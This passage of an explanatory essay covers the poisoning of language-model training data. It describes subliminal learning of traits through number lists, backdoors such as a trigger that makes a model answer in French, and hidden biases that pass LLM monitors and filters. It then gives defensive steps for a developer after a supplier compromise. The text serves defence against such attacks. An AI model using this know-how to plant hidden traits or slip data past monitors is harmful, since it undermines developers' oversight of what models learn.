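The wording matters because of *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest, without showing it the instruction. The student often comes to name the owl as its favourite animal.

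*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues got similar results with computer code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning, and adds that traits can also pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. So a developer who keeps only code and mathematics that a checker has found correct still has this problem, because a model can also learn from how the author of a solution chose to write it.

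The effect depends on several conditions, and researchers disagree about some of them.

Subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and the student started as copies of the same model. For example, a teacher's love of owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's instruction pushes its internal activity in a certain direction, which the student then learns from the data. Part of that direction is specific to the teacher's model, so it has less effect on a different one.

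Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student whose weights could all change freely named the cat 3% of the time, while one that trained only a very small adapter named it 87% of the time. An earlier paper by Nief and colleagues had concluded that this transfer of preference was a by-product of adapters, but Feng and colleagues also produced it by limiting the model's changes in other ways. This is a problem for developers, who might expect such limits to protect them. More data also strengthened the effect, as long as the examples were new.

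Some traits don't transfer from a teacher model to its student. In one set of experiments, the traits that failed to transfer, such as a preference for raccoons, were the same ones that researchers couldn't produce by steering the model's internal activity directly. More complicated behaviour can transfer partially. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names or French, answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on prompts with men's names. The students never matched the teacher, and Dubiński and colleagues stress that the results depend heavily on the setup.

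*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports similar conditions for social biases hidden in harmless-looking text. The teacher had to be misaligned already, the two models had to be compatible, and the type of text had to leave the teacher some freedom. Creative writing carried more bias than code, which is one reason to prefer tested code to stories when the developer can't trust either supplier.

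The developer can reduce the risk by refusing text written by any model related to the one they are training. But if the supplier may be compromised, its statement about which model wrote the text is weak evidence. A developer who builds on a public model is at greater risk because the attacker can download the same model.

### What screening can and can't find

Many developers screen training data by checking it against lists of forbidden words or having a language model read each item. Screening takes few resources and is worth doing because it catches clumsy attacks, such as documents with obvious gibberish or openly harmful instructions.

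Filtering or rewriting the data is much weaker against an attacker who knows about the defence. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences of this kind on sets of short answers to everyday questions that carried a hidden liking for, say, the United Kingdom. None reliably removed it, including a language model told exactly what to look for and a defence that rewrote every answer. The liking also passed to models from other companies. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses and still make a small research model misaligned.

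The attack that Draganov and colleagues tested depended on the percentage of affected answers, unlike the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, which needed only a fixed number. Some 2,000 affected answers out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. This attack would therefore be difficult for someone who controls only one small supplier, and is mainly a danger when the attacker controls most of the data.

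A whole dataset can also reveal what no single item does. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the list for a clean model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences. They then looked up the 20 topics nearest to that average.

| What the investigator knows | Hidden topics found | False alarms |
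|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answers | 97% | 7% |
| Not which model wrote them | 57% | 11% |

The method often found only the general area of a bias, such as religion instead of Catholicism. Every dataset in the test was fully poisoned with a single bias, so the method would presumably do worse on a mixture. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes another method, which searches for an instruction that would explain the data. It recovered hidden traits such as flattery from data that researchers had selected to teach those traits.

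Researchers disagree about how well hidden the bias is. Feng and colleagues describe later work in which people and language models could often spot traces of it by reading the answers, and some researchers think these traces explain why it passes between unrelated models. But removing the visible traces may not be enough. Jürß and Liò cite an experiment by Dixit in which deleting every harmful action from AI agents' records left the resulting misbehaviour intact.

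A clean screening result is therefore weak evidence that data is safe when all of it may come from an attacker. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with tests of whole datasets and of the finished model. When they audited models, they sometimes detected the attack, but less often when a password was needed to trigger the behaviour.

### A dataset of true statements

An attacker can also mislead by withholding true reports, and a signed count doesn't reveal this if the supplier discards those reports before counting. Suppose 30% of a city's taps give 18 micrograms of lead per litre and the rest give 4, so the average is 8.2. Supplier B delivers every low report but only one in ten of the high ones. Each report it delivers is true, and a developer who retests the same tap will confirm it, but high readings make up only about 4% of the delivered reports and their average is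 4.6.

Buying more reports from B makes things worse, because the developer becomes very confident of the wrong figure. The average of 100 reports is uncertain by about 0.6 micrograms either way, and the average of 10,000 by only 0.06. The forum post *Categorizing Selection Effects* makes the same point about biased samples in general. The developer can fix the problem by choosing which taps to test. If they test 100 at random, about 30 will give the high reading, not the four they would expect from B's reports.

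Selecting which data to keep can also change how a model behaves. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) picked a subset of an existing dataset that contained no Spanish, without altering any item, and a model trained on the subset answered in Spanish. Their explanation is that almost any item pushes a model very slightly towards or away from almost any behaviour. Suppose each push has a strength of 0.01. Ten thousand pushes in random directions mostly cancel, leaving a total of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$, whereas ten thousand chosen to push in the same direction add up to 100. Lecture notes from MIT suggest that such data strengthens tendencies the model already had rather than teaching it anything entirely new.

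Unlike the number lists, these subsets also worked on models from other families. A developer can weaken the effect by randomly sampling what the supplier offers, but only if the supplier shows the whole collection rather than a preselected part.

### Restricting or rejecting the rest

The developer will be left with some data they can neither confirm nor check. They can still use it to train models in which a hidden behaviour would do little harm. For example, a small model that sorts water reports by language needs no access to the internet, private files or a command line, and a person can review its output. The developer shouldn't let such a model write training data for other models, because subliminal learning could pass its faults on to them.

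Developers might also become able to confine what a model learns from doubtful data to a removable part of the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises research that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters so that developers can delete it after training. That research was about knowledge the developer had already identified as dangerous. The method may not confine a backdoor nobody has noticed, so I would not expect a developer to rely on it yet.

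Rejection is often cheaper than it looks. Suppose replacing the doubtful documents would cost $50,000, and a backdoor in the finished model would cost $20 million. The developer should then reject them if the chance of a backdoor is above

$$\frac{50{,}000}{20{,}000{,}000} = 0.25\%$$

Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, but few developers could honestly put it below one in 400 after an intruder has had access to every supplier's account. By this calculation, keeping the data makes sense only if it is irreplaceable or the model can do little damage.

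### When the compromise comes to light after training

By October the developer has probably trained on the documents already. The response has four steps.

The developer downloaded the documents on 20 May and needs to know whether the compromise began before then. The login provider passed a security audit on 2 May, and the first certificate known to be forged is from 14 June. If the suppliers kept offline lists of the certificates they requested, the developer can compare those lists with the public log and may find an earlier forgery. Without better evidence, the developer should assume the compromise began on 2 May, because the earlier date is safer, as it is with a revoked key.

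**Find the affected models.** Signed records of each training run make this quick. The developer has to follow the data through every later model, as in this example:

| Model | How the developer made it | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained on the April collection | No |
| 2 | Trained on the June collection, which includes the suppliers' documents | Yes |
| 3 | Fine-tuned from model 2 on clean data | Yes |
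| 4 | Trained on text that model 2 wrote | Possibly |

Model 3 stays on the list because later training on clean data didn't remove the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted. The developer should at least revoke these models' permission to run commands or spend money until it has replaced them.

The developer restores the last trusted snapshot, the collection of 1 May, and checks it against a hash stored offline. The filtering programs and keys need the same check, because the intruder may have changed them too. The snapshot is free of this intruder's changes, but it may still contain someone else's. The developer should keep an isolated copy of the suspect documents for the investigation.

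A developer can retrain the model without the suspect data. If a model first trained on a suspect document at update 12,400 of 18,000, the developer can resume from the checkpoint at update 12,000 and repeat only a third of the run. But most training programs shuffle their data, so suspect documents appear almost immediately and the developer has to restart the run. A developer can prepare for this by leaving the least trusted data until the end of training and saving a checkpoint just before it. However, no clean data then follows the doubtful data, and clean data might have weakened a backdoor slightly.

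### A decision on the million documents

Suppose the five suppliers sold different kinds of material, and the developer has spent two weeks on the first three options.

| Supplier | What the developer found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A, news articles | 300 randomly chosen articles match printed copies in a library | Use only in a model with no permissions |
| B, reports on tap water | 30 of 100 randomly chosen taps have high lead levels, against 4% in the reports | Reject |
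| C, answers written by a language model | No way to check who or what wrote them | Reject |
| D, technical documents | 199,700 of 200,000 match a backup disk that D unplugged in April | Keep the matching ones |
| E, programs and proofs | 140,000 pass the developer's own tests or proof checker | Strip the comments, then use in a coding model with no permissions |

A's articles look fine, but some could still be forged even though all 300 in the sample matched. If 1% of the collection, or 2,000 articles, were forged, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. If the library has a digital archive that the intruder couldn't reach, the developer could keep more of A's articles by comparing every one with the library's copy.

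D's 300 mismatches may be forgeries or ordinary corrections, and D can check them by hand. Of the million documents, only D's other 199,700 go into the developer's main model. This decision assumes that the developer can still trust D itself, as it did before the intrusion. If D's employees are also under suspicion, the backup disk proves nothing about what they wrote, and D's documents should be treated like A's. The developer then can't use any of the million documents in its main model and has to buy or collect new ones from somebody else.
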